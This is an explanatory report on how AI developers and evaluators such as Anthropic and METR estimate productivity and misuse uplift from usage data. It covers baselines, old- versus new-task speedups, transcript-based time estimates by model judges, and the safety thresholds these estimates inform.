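# Estimating productivity gains and added harm from AI developers' own usage data

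## What usage data contain and what an uplift estimate claims

Usage data are the records AI developers hold of how people use their models, including stored conversations, logs of AI agents at work, code repositories, answers to staff surveys, and cases of abuse. Developers use them to estimate how much a model speeds up ordinary work, how much it speeds up AI research, and how much it would help someone who wants to do harm. All three are usually called uplift, which is the difference a model makes to an outcome compared with a stated situation without it.

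AI can make a developer's researchers much more productive without speeding up its research as much, because progress in AI also depends on computing power. A researcher who codes four times as fast doesn't get four times as many chips to test ideas on. In April 2026 Anthropic published estimates of both effects in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated that they were roughly four times as productive with the model as they would have been without AI, but the company did not conclude that its research was moving twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives one set of assumptions under which researchers become 2.83 times as productive but research as a whole becomes only 1.77 times as fast.

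### Who appears in the records

Customer transcripts are the largest source of usage data. Each one is the saved text of a conversation or agent session. Transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose the developer's product, so they leave out people who don't use AI, people who use a competitor's model, and tasks that users thought not worth bringing to a chatbot. Heavy users count many times over if the developer averages across conversations instead of across people. Transcripts also don't include the time somebody spends checking or rewriting the answer after the session ends.

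Internal agent logs hold the same sort of material for the developer's own staff: what an agent did, step by step, and where an employee stepped in. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. This ratio measures activity, and much of the output presumably goes unread, since the same study found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Everyone in these logs works at an AI company. The logs omit work done away from the agent, such as meetings, reading and thinking about what to try next, and may also omit a correction made the next morning in a text editor. These gaps matter when a developer has a model judge, a language model that rates transcripts, decide whether a session succeeded.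 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections.

Code and work records cover finished work, such as merged code, closed sales and processed contracts. They include people who never used an AI tool and, unlike logs of AI use, go back to the years before the tools existed. Anthropic could therefore show that the amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and was eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The records leave out work that produces no file, such as dropping a bad experiment before running it. The average also depends on who counts as a contributor. Kwa points out that Anthropic's chart counts anyone who authored code in the trailing twelve months, so a salesperson who starts committing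 scripts is included in the average.

Surveys ask staff about their own use and, unlike the other records, include respondents' guesses at how the work would have gone without AI. In an earlier study of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic combined a survey with interviews and coding logs, and respondents reported using Claude in 60% of their work and getting a 50% productivity boost. Surveys miss anyone who doesn't answer, and the results can depend heavily on who responds. When METR (2026) surveyed workers about the value AI added, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspects that they were thinking of earlier findings that people overrate their gains.

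Detected misuse differs from other usage data because it includes only the accounts and conversations that a developer's filters or investigators caught. It leaves out people who evaded detection, used another company's model, or gave up after a refusal. The number of cases can rise because misuse rose or because the filters improved, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. A detected case is evidence that somebody attempted misuse, but not that the model helped them more than a search engine would have.

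### A comparison with one side unobserved

Write $Y_1$ for the outcome with the model and $Y_0$ for the outcome without it. Productivity estimates usually give a ratio,

$$U = \frac{Y_1}{Y_0},$$

while for misuse a difference is often more natural, say the probability that an attack succeeds with the model minus the probability that it succeeds without. Either way the records contain at best $Y_1$. Nobody does the same job twice, once with the model and once without, starting each time from the same knowledge. Somebody has to supply $Y_0$.

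Anthropic describes a case in which training jobs started to crash by the tens of thousands after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which took about two hours to trace the crashes to one debugging flag and check that a fix worked. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. The two hours could come from a log, but the two to three days are a judgement about something that didn't happen. Assuming eight-hour days, that judgement implies that the work went 8 to 12 times as fast. If a colleague would have recognized the flag within four hours, the factor is 2, but the log would be the same.

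$Y_0$ comes from the *baseline*, which can be no AI or an older model. For example, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, so the same answers imply a factor of only about two against a Mythos 5 baseline.

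Every baseline comes from a particular group of people, tools or tasks, called the *comparison class*. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with people from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The model's average score beat three quarters of them but did not beat the best one. The same scores would presumably have put the model at the top of a group of biology undergraduates.

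A *selection effect* is a bias that arises because the recorded cases differ from the unrecorded ones. In an example from Anthropic, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the human's 64% of the time at 129 moments picked because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 moments where the human's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic picked the 129 moments on purpose and warns against reading the 64% as a like-for-like comparison. In most usage data, the selection is unintended and there is no second set of cases to show how large its effect is.

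A *randomized trial* removes the selection problem by randomly assigning AI access to people or tasks. In METR's early 2025 trial, each coding task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use by an experienced open-source developer. According to Kwa's summary, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown provides little evidence about current models. The gap between belief and measurement is harder to dismiss, because most surveys rely on the same kind of belief.

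### Factors and percentages

Estimates of time saved come in two forms, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. The time savings factor $f$ is the estimated time for a task without AI divided by the time with AI. The share of time saved is then

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{f}, \qquad\text{and conversely}\qquad f = \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

| Time savings factor $f$ | Share of time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
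| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

When the share of time saved is already high, a small change in it produces a large change in the speedup factor. Going from 80% to 90% saved doubles the factor from 5 to 10. Someone who saves 85% of the time but reports 90% inflates the factor from 6.7 to 10.

Percentage productivity gains are also easy to confuse with percentage time savings. A 50% productivity boost, the figure in Anthropic's earlier staff survey, normally means 50% more output in the same hours. That is a factor of 1.5, or a third less time for the same output, whereas saving 50% of the time is a factor of 2.

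The mean of several speedup factors is also a poor measure of the overall speedup. Suppose two tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI speeds up one tenfold and the other not at all. The mean factor is 5.5, but the total time falls from 120 minutes to 66, a factor of about 1.8. Averaging the percentages of time saved works better. The mean of 90% and 0% is 45%, which is the share of the two hours saved. This holds if each task is weighted by its time without AI, but that time is again unobserved.

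### What rests on the estimates

Some of these numbers are used directly in safety decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The company's August risk report covered newer models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying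 she thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself looks crossed, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's misuse thresholds for chemical and biological weapons distinguish capabilities related to known weapons (CB-1) from those related to novel ones (CB-2). In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for previous models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It was still an open question how large the uplift would be and which actors would benefit.

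The same records can also be used for economic forecasting. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator of how AI will change hiring and the demand for labour elsewhere. It may be, but Anthropic is a very atypical firm, with two advantages that an accountancy firm, for example, lacks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, notes that researchers at leading AI companies know the models' strengths and weaknesses unusually well, and that developers tend to tailor new models to the work these researchers do.

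The workshop's participants were roughly split between those who expected rapid progress to very advanced AI and those who expected an earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data on automation will settle the disagreement, since each group can explain away awkward evidence. Some people would change their views a lot in response to a number they trusted. The full title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that the author would then "radically shorten" his timelines, though he complains that it is publicly unclear what the fourfold claim means.

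### Why outsiders struggle to check them

The developer has reasons to prefer either a high or a low uplift estimate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that the company said in its filing that the code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and that it presented the use of Claude to build the next Claude as something that strengthens its lead. A large uplift is good news for investors, but under a safety policy with a threshold at a doubling of research pace, it also brings the company closer to having to take whatever extra precautions the threshold triggers. This doesn't show that anyone distorted a figure, but it means that readers can't correct for the developer's interest by simply lowering every estimate.

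The records are private. According to Toner and colleagues, outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases because companies have little incentive to collect the information and much of it is commercially sensitive. They add that some firms may share selectively to support a story that attracts investment. The best evidence can also be the hardest to publish. In April, Anthropic argued that human research, not help from AI, explained a recent jump in its models' capabilities. It said its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, which was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

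Outside review of a developer's internal data has limits, because the developer can withhold evidence from publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and let it interview staff, then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

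## Choosing the baseline for a productivity estimate

Even someone with access to all of a developer's internal records would have to choose what to compare them with. There are several correct ways to measure how much more productive AI makes a person, because AI changes which tasks people do as well as how long each one takes. One can compare the time needed with and without AI for the tasks the person would have done without it, or for the tasks the person does now. One can also compare the value of the work, regardless of which tasks it involved.

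### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In METR (2026), "old tasks" are what someone would do on a typical day before AI, and "new tasks" are what the same person chooses to do knowing that AI is available, whether or not they use it.

*Speed uplift* is how much faster someone does a given set of tasks, so the old and new tasks each have their own figure. Write $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ for how many times a person does task $j$ without and with AI, and $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ for the hours it takes each time. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define

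$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}.$$

*Value uplift* is how much more valuable a person's total output is for the same working time. If $u$ measures what the person is trying to maximize, such as profit or number of papers, value uplift equals $u(x^1)/u(x^0)$.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so now writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. Value uplift lies between the two, and is 41% if value is the square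 root of documents times pull requests. The range widens quickly with larger speedups. When a pull request goes from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks.

The old-task figure is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of shifting time towards work that AI speeds up. The new-task figure is the highest because it assumes that someone without AI would have done a set of tasks that only makes sense with AI. Economists have the same problem with the cost of living, where the answer depends on whether they price last year's shopping or this year's. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who never bought gold gains almost nothing, judged by their old shopping list. But suppose they now spend 1% of their annual income on gold goods.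 Those goods would have cost a whole year's income at the old price, so the person is about twice as rich, judged by the new list.

METR's ordering holds only for people who have accurate beliefs about where AI helps and divide their time well. People who wrongly believe that AI speeds them up, as the developers in METR's early 2025 trial did, could move their time towards tasks that AI slows down. METR also notes that people spend time on AI partly to learn how to use it, and that there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks. It says these complications could reverse the order in practice.

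Value is also much harder to measure than time. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes, with a single study typically using five.

### An invented week

The numbers in this example are made up. An analyst works 40 hours a week, doing core tasks first and then dashboards if there is time. There are only 60 core tasks each week.

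| | Core tasks | Dashboards |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each without AI | 1 | 4 |
| Hours each with AI | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of each | 1 | 0.3 |
| Number done in 40 hours without AI | 40 | 0 |
| Number done in 40 hours with AI | 60 | 50 |

Without AI, the analyst makes no dashboards, because an hour spent on them would produce a value of 0.075, compared with 1 for an hour of core work. With AI, the 60 core tasks take 30 hours, which leaves 10 hours to make 50 dashboards.

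If we take the new tasks as the baseline, the week's work would have taken 260 hours by hand, 60 for the core tasks and 200 for the dashboards. The analyst did it in 40 hours, which is 6.5 times as fast. If we take the old tasks as the baseline, the analyst does 40 core tasks in 20 hours instead of 40, which is twice as fast. The value of the week's output rises from 40 to 75, a factor of about 1.9, with 60 coming from the core tasks and 15 from the dashboards. The dashboards therefore account for 77% of the hours behind the 6.5 figure but 20% of the value.

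Value uplift is slightly below the old-task figure here, which contradicts METR's ordering. The proof in *Formal Uplift* assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, but this office has only 60 core tasks. If it had 80, the analyst would have done them all, and both figures would be 2.

The shortage also means that two reasonable questions about value have very different answers. The first is what fraction of this week's value the analyst would have produced without AI. The answer is 40/75, which gives the factor of 1.9 again. The second is how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. The answer is 260 hours, because slowly making dashboards by hand is the only way to raise the value from 60 to 75. METR asked technical workers both kinds of question, expecting the answers to match, and found a meaningful discrepancy. A limited supply of core work could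 be one reason for it.

### How much of the work is new

Task substitution means doing tasks that would have been left undone if AI had not reduced the effort they take. The most widely quoted measurement comes from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Their examples included scaling up projects, interactive dashboards, tedious documentation and testing, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. In Claude Code transcripts from the same period, Anthropic classified 8.6% of tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that staff would normally put off.

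The 27% is a rough figure. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study, staff chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, starting at 0–20%, so answers of zero and 19% fell in the same band. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, each zero counted as 10%. The 27% is also a share of work done with Claude, not of all work. Staff reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, so the new tasks would be about 16% of everything they did, if both answers measure work in the same way.

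METR found a larger share in a much smaller sample. For its study of coding transcripts from seven of its technical staff, one person reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time that the person's work would have taken by hand. If such work makes up 47% of the by-hand hours behind a time savings factor of 10, counting it as worthless while still counting the time spent on it reduces the factor to 5.3. Eight pull requests by one person are too few to correct anyone else's figures, but they show that the adjustment can be large.

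Both shares are probably out of date. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and METR's transcripts are from January 2026. Agents have since become able to finish much longer projects, and METR expects people to shift towards work that uses this ability. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which somebody does only because AI has made it quick and which adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps, each of which would once have taken months, when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. He had built essentially none before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to those months.

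Sorting transcripts by type of work doesn't remove the problem, because people can also substitute within a type. Suppose a clerk spends as much of the week on memos as before, and Claude makes the memos in the transcripts five times as fast to write. METR argues that memo writing may not have become five times as productive, because the clerk may now be writing different memos, of the kind Claude handles well, and the older kind may be hardly any faster to write. With enough switching, a very high speedup on the recorded tasks is compatible with a tiny gain in value.

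The estimate also depends on whether the data on how people divide their time come from before or after they started using AI. Cunningham calculates the gain from a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of working time. If people switch fairly readily between these tasks and the rest (an elasticity of substitution of 2), output rises by 40% if the 10% was measured before AI and by 8.7% if it was measured after. A developer's logs of AI use only show how people divide their time after they start using AI.

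### What the new work is worth

Work that nobody would have done by hand can still be valuable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* makes this point in response to the 27% figure, arguing that the work had been impractical because it took too long, not because it lacked value. Anthropic's study offers some support for this. The team that trains the company's base models used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that was running extra experiments. An extra experiment can change how a company trains its next model, while most dashboards are unlikely to have that effect. Anthropic also argues that small fixes could add up, since a better tool saves time on every later use. METR accepts that speed measures can miss higher-value work that AI makes possible.

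In the invented week, the same log of hours and tasks is consistent with a value uplift of 1.5 or 6.4, depending on how much a dashboard was worth. The analyst made no dashboards by hand, which implies only that a dashboard was worth less than the four core tasks that would have fitted into the same time. If it was worth 3.9, the analyst would still have made none without AI and, if only 50 were needed, would have made the same 50 with it. The value of the week would then be 60 + 195 = 255, and value uplift would be 6.4. If the dashboards were worth next to nothing, value uplift would be 1.5.

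Kwa derives a lower limit in a similar way. People who choose to do a task with AI must think it worth the time it still takes. He says that most of his colleagues get a speedup of less than 25 times on barely useful code. Such code, if it would take an hour to write by hand, should therefore be worth at least 4% as much as the ordinary code they could have written in an hour. The limit isn't very informative, and it depends on people choosing sensibly. Kwa points out that writing code has become more fun, which could lead people to spend more time on it than the results justify.

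A high share of new work is therefore a reason to distrust a new-task speedup, but it doesn't show how far to reduce the estimate. Deciding that requires looking at what the work was for. One of Kwa's examples of barely useful code is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. That would be wasteful in most weeks but very valuable in a week when the check failed. A developer could follow up a sample of its extra experiments and count how many changed a later decision, which would be better evidence of value than another estimate of hours saved.

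### No AI, older AI and whose time

Whichever tasks an estimate holds fixed, researchers also need to specify the alternative to the current model and the person doing the work, because these choices change what the estimate measures.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No AI at all | How much of today's output depends on AI? |
| Last year's tools | How fast are the gains growing? |
| The previous model | What does the new release add? |
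| A generic professional | How long would a competent outsider need? |
| The specialist who does the work | How much time does this person save? |

If a safety threshold is set at AI doubling the pace of research, the pace needs to be measured against a no-AI baseline. Comparing each model only with the previous one can easily hide a doubling. Four successive releases that each increase the pace by 20% look unremarkable individually, but together they multiply it by 2.07.

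Kwa's figures for Anthropic's code show how much the baseline matters. Compared with 2021–2024, code per person was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It was 5.8 times as high in the first quarter of 2026, with Mythos Preview, and 8 times as high in the second. Measured against the previous quarter, the last two increases are factors of 2.3 and 1.4. The quarterly comparison is less distorted if AI writes longer code than people do for the same purpose, because AI was already writing most of the code when each comparison began. Any such difference inflates the 8 much more than the 1.4. But staff were also getting better at using the tools over those months, and the quarterly figures include that improvement in the new model's apparent effect.

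If the baseline is last year's tools, the available evidence is mostly people's memory. METR's respondents put the value of their work at 1.3 times the no-AI level for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, which implies a gain over the year of a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic's staff remembered a productivity boost of 20% in the summer of 2024 and reported 50% a year later, a gain of a factor of 1.25. An advantage of this baseline is that if respondents exaggerate both answers by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out of the ratio. However, people may well misremember the earlier year differently from how they misjudge the present.

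The choice of person can matter more than the choice of tool. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues as the people who maintained the code. Suppose a fix takes a maintainer two hours by hand and one hour with AI, and would take a contractor ten hours by hand. The time savings factor is 2 against the maintainer's own time and 10 against the contractor's. Most such gaps are probably smaller. *U Owns the Code That Changes* (Borg, Tornhill and Mones, 2023) examined 40 company code repositories and found that, in low-quality code, developers who had written little of it needed 45% more time for small changes and 93% more for large ones, which is still enough to nearly double an estimate. METR lists this kind of gap among the reasons its transcript figures are probably too high, because it asked a model judge how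 long an experienced software engineer would need, while its staff mostly do work they specialize in.

For work outside someone's specialism, the bias can run in the opposite direction. One back-end engineer at Anthropic built a complex user interface with Claude and said that finishing it in time would have been impossible otherwise. The speedup is enormous compared with the engineer's own unaided time, but it might be small compared with the time of a colleague who specializes in interfaces. Neither figure is clearly the right one, because without Claude the company would presumably have asked that colleague, if they had time to spare, or gone without the interface.

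### Why the no-AI baseline is disappearing

The simplest no-AI baseline is a past period. Anthropic uses its code from 2021–2024, but during that period engineers were already copying suggestions from Claude, before it could run code itself. The comparison is therefore with a period of light AI use, at a smaller company with different projects.

It is becoming difficult to get people to work without AI. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, in which 57 open-source developers submitted tasks and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than before declined because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding some tasks back for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to the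 no-AI group. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Since the missing people and tasks are those with the largest expected gains, METR thinks the experiment understates the speedup. Transcripts have the opposite bias, because people bring AI the tasks it does well.

Such an experiment also doesn't hold either the old or the new tasks fixed. METR suspects that participants chose tasks as if each would take somewhere between its time without AI and its time with AI, because they didn't know whether they would be able to use it. Some developers said that agents had led them to take on different kinds of task, so even a precise result would be hard to convert into value.

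Sudden losses of access avoid the problem of volunteers. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes earlier research on GitHub users in Italy during the country's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work. *AIDA* (2026) studies people who run automated trading programs on blockchains during AI outages lasting between one hour and a day. They released about 15% fewer new trading programs over the day of an outage and the three days after it, with a rebound on the third day. The different results may reflect better tools and heavier dependence, but the two groups do such different work that the comparison is weak. The rebound suggests that some people waited for the outage to end. An outage of a few hours mostly shows what people can postpone, and gives little evidence of how they would work if they lost AI permanently.

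Even a long withdrawal of AI would not bring back the old way of working. In Anthropic's interviews, some engineers worried that their skills were fading, and some said they worked with colleagues less. One, who asks far more questions than before, estimated that 80–90% of them go to Claude. If Anthropic switched Claude off for a month, it would be measuring people who are out of practice, in teams that have lost some of the habit of helping each other. They would probably do worse than if AI had never arrived. The measured uplift would be a good estimate of how much the company now depends on AI, but too high an estimate of how much AI has added.

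Cunningham suggests making AI slightly less convenient to use, rather than taking it away, to learn about its value. People might have to wait longer for an answer, or solve puzzles for five minutes before each task. If they drop a task because of the extra five minutes, it was worth little more to them than the time it already took with AI, however many hours it would have taken by hand.

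## Estimating time saved from transcripts

Experiments that take AI away from people are getting harder to run, whereas transcripts accumulate through ordinary use. Transcripts record what a person did with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. Anthropic and METR have both had a model read each transcript and estimate that time.

### Two prompts and a ratio

The basic method comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which covers 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. It has four steps:

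1. Claude reads a conversation and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need for the tasks the assistant did. The prompt tells Claude to assume that this person has the necessary skills, background information and tools.
2. Claude reads the same conversation with a different prompt and estimates how many minutes the user spent. It considers the number of messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and time for thinking and checking.
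3. Anthropic sorts the conversations by task, using O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and takes the median of each time estimate for each task.
4. Anthropic converts the ratio of the two times into a share of time saved.

Both times are therefore guesses. Nobody timed the users, and Claude has to infer their minutes from the text.

Claude estimated that the tasks would take 1.4 hours on average without AI, which Anthropic values at $55 of labour, and that AI saved about 80% of the time, a time savings factor of 5. For most tasks, the estimated saving was between 50% and 95%, or a factor of 2 to 20. It was only 20% for checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do this quickly, and about 95% for compiling information from reports.

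The most extreme case that Anthropic describes is curriculum development. Claude estimated 4.5 hours for a professional and 11 minutes for the user, so

$$f = \frac{270}{11} \approx 24.5, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{11}{270} \approx 96\%.$$

Suppose the user is a teacher who then spends an hour adapting the material to a particular class. The time with AI becomes 71 minutes and the factor drops to 3.8. If this teacher also knows the course well and would have needed only two hours by hand, the factor is 1.7. The transcript would be the same in all three cases. Claude is prompted to include directly relevant work outside the conversation, such as running code, but it can't see how long that work took.

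### Counting typed messages

Amy Deng of METR adapted the method to coding agents in February 2026. She used 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Her main change was to measure how long the work took with AI instead of having a model guess. She divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who types at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:33 has used two windows, so the method records 20 minutes.

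Deng used two models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarized what the agent had done, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full context would need to produce the "net successful output". Deng instructed GPT-5 to count no time for requests that the user rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for explaining code the agent had written in the same session. It was also supposed to ignore trivial bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed. For a long design document, it counted the time needed to settle on the design, not to write it down.

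These exclusions make the estimate stricter than Anthropic's. If someone asks for one feature, gives up on it and gets a different one built, Deng's judge credits only the feature that worked, but the time the person spent on both still counts. Anthropic's prompt covers the tasks the assistant did and has no instruction to leave out failures.

Deng calculated a factor for each person on each day they used Claude Code. The estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 once she allowed for variation between days.

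| Staff member | Main agents running at once | Hours a day using Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Deng calls these factors a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became, partly because most of them spent much of the day on other things. In her example, a researcher codes for four hours with a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, that eight-hour day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the overall factor is 2.5. Task substitution lowers the gain in value further. The bound is soft because staff may also have used AI outside Claude Code. If a chatbot made some other part of the day much faster, the overall gain could exceed the coding factor, although she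 thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

### Several agents at once

Running agents in parallel raises the factor even if no agent works any faster. Suppose an engineer types messages in three 10-minute windows while supervising one agent, and the judge thinks the result would have taken 90 minutes by hand. The factor is 90/30, or 3. If the engineer also supervises a second agent during the same windows, and it produces another 90 minutes' worth of work, each window still counts once, so the factor is 180/30, or 6. If switching between the two agents adds a fourth window, the factor is 180/40, or 4.5.

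This can be a real gain, because the engineer's attention is limited and the same half hour of it now produces twice as much. Staff member A organized his work around it. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, which sometimes let agents run by themselves for one to three hours or more, and he often had more than ten terminal sessions open. An experiment that gives people one task at a time, as METR's early 2025 trial did, would miss most of this gain, and Deng thinks the trial's design may understate what AI can do. Many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which METR (2026) says complicates any measure based on time per task.

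The relationship between parallel agents and the factor is only a correlation, and it depends heavily on A, who also used Claude Code for more than 11 hours a day, nearly three times as long as anyone else. The pattern is weaker among the others. F ran slightly more agents than D or E but had a lower factor than either.

Parallel work also makes the time with AI harder to measure. A's highest factor for a single transcript was 196. He had sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and the judge estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes by hand. For single transcripts, Deng divided each window equally among the sessions the person was using, so a factor of 196 means that about four minutes of A's time were counted for this one. He presumably needed longer than that to read an evaluation of 23 tools, but reading without typing isn't counted.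 If he read for another hour without sending a message, including that hour would lower the factor to about 12.

### Testing the judge

Anthropic ran two tests of Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. In the first, it reworded the prompt, for example by asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" instead of a "skilled professional", and ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The estimates from different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale.

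The second test compared Claude's estimates with recorded times. Anthropic used 1,000 tickets (written requests for a fix or a feature) from open-source software projects where developers had estimated how long the work would take and then tracked the actual time. The rank correlation with the tracked times was 0.50 for the developers' estimates and 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Rank correlation measures only how well the estimates order the tasks from shortest to longest. Claude did this almost as well as the developers, even though they knew the code and it saw only each ticket's title and description. Giving Claude ten worked examples hardly helped: its rank correlation fell to 0.39, while its log correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.48.

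Deng checked her judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated another eight from the resulting code changes and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with occasional larger misses, and the log correlation was 0.83.

| Who estimates | What they see | Compared with | Log correlation |
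|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The ticket and the whole project | Tracked time | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Title and description of the ticket | Tracked time | 0.46 |
| METR's judge | Summary of a session with its code changes | Staff estimates | 0.83 |

METR's judge and the developers were tested on different things, so these correlations don't show that the judge is better. The developers had to predict how long a task would actually take before doing it, while the judge had to match people's estimates for work that was already finished. If METR's staff misjudge how long they would have needed by hand, a judge that agrees with them perfectly is wrong by the same amount.

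Neither of Anthropic's tests closely matches the real use. For the tickets, Claude had to give a number without any explanation, while for transcripts it sees the finished work and reasons for a few sentences first. Both differences probably help it on transcripts, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to validate the estimates it uses. The tests also don't cover the estimates of how many minutes users spent, which make up the other half of the ratio.

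### Right order, wrong level

A correlation is insensitive to some of the errors that matter most here. Write $t$ for the true time without AI and $\hat t$ for the judge's estimate, and suppose that

$$\log \hat t = a + b \log t + e,$$

where $e$ is random error. The constant $a$ shifts every estimate by the same proportion. If the judge triples every time, $a$ equals $\log 3$ and every time savings factor is three times too large, but the correlation doesn't change at all.

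If $b$ is less than 1, the estimates are compressed, so they are too long for short tasks and too short for long tasks. Anthropic found this pattern in the ticket test. In the invented example below, the estimates follow $\hat t = 2\sqrt{t}$, with times in hours.

| True time by hand | Judge's estimate | Effect on the time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 times too high |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 times too high |
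| 4 hours | 4 hours | Correct |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | Half the true value |

The judge puts all four tasks in the right order, and both the rank correlation and the log correlation are 1. Yet someone who spends 15 minutes on the shortest task with AI, and would have spent 15 minutes without it, appears to have worked four times as fast. The effect of compression depends on the mix of tasks. Most chat tasks are fairly short, so compression could inflate the typical speedup. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate how long the tickets took overall, and concludes that true task lengths may be slightly shorter than it reports.

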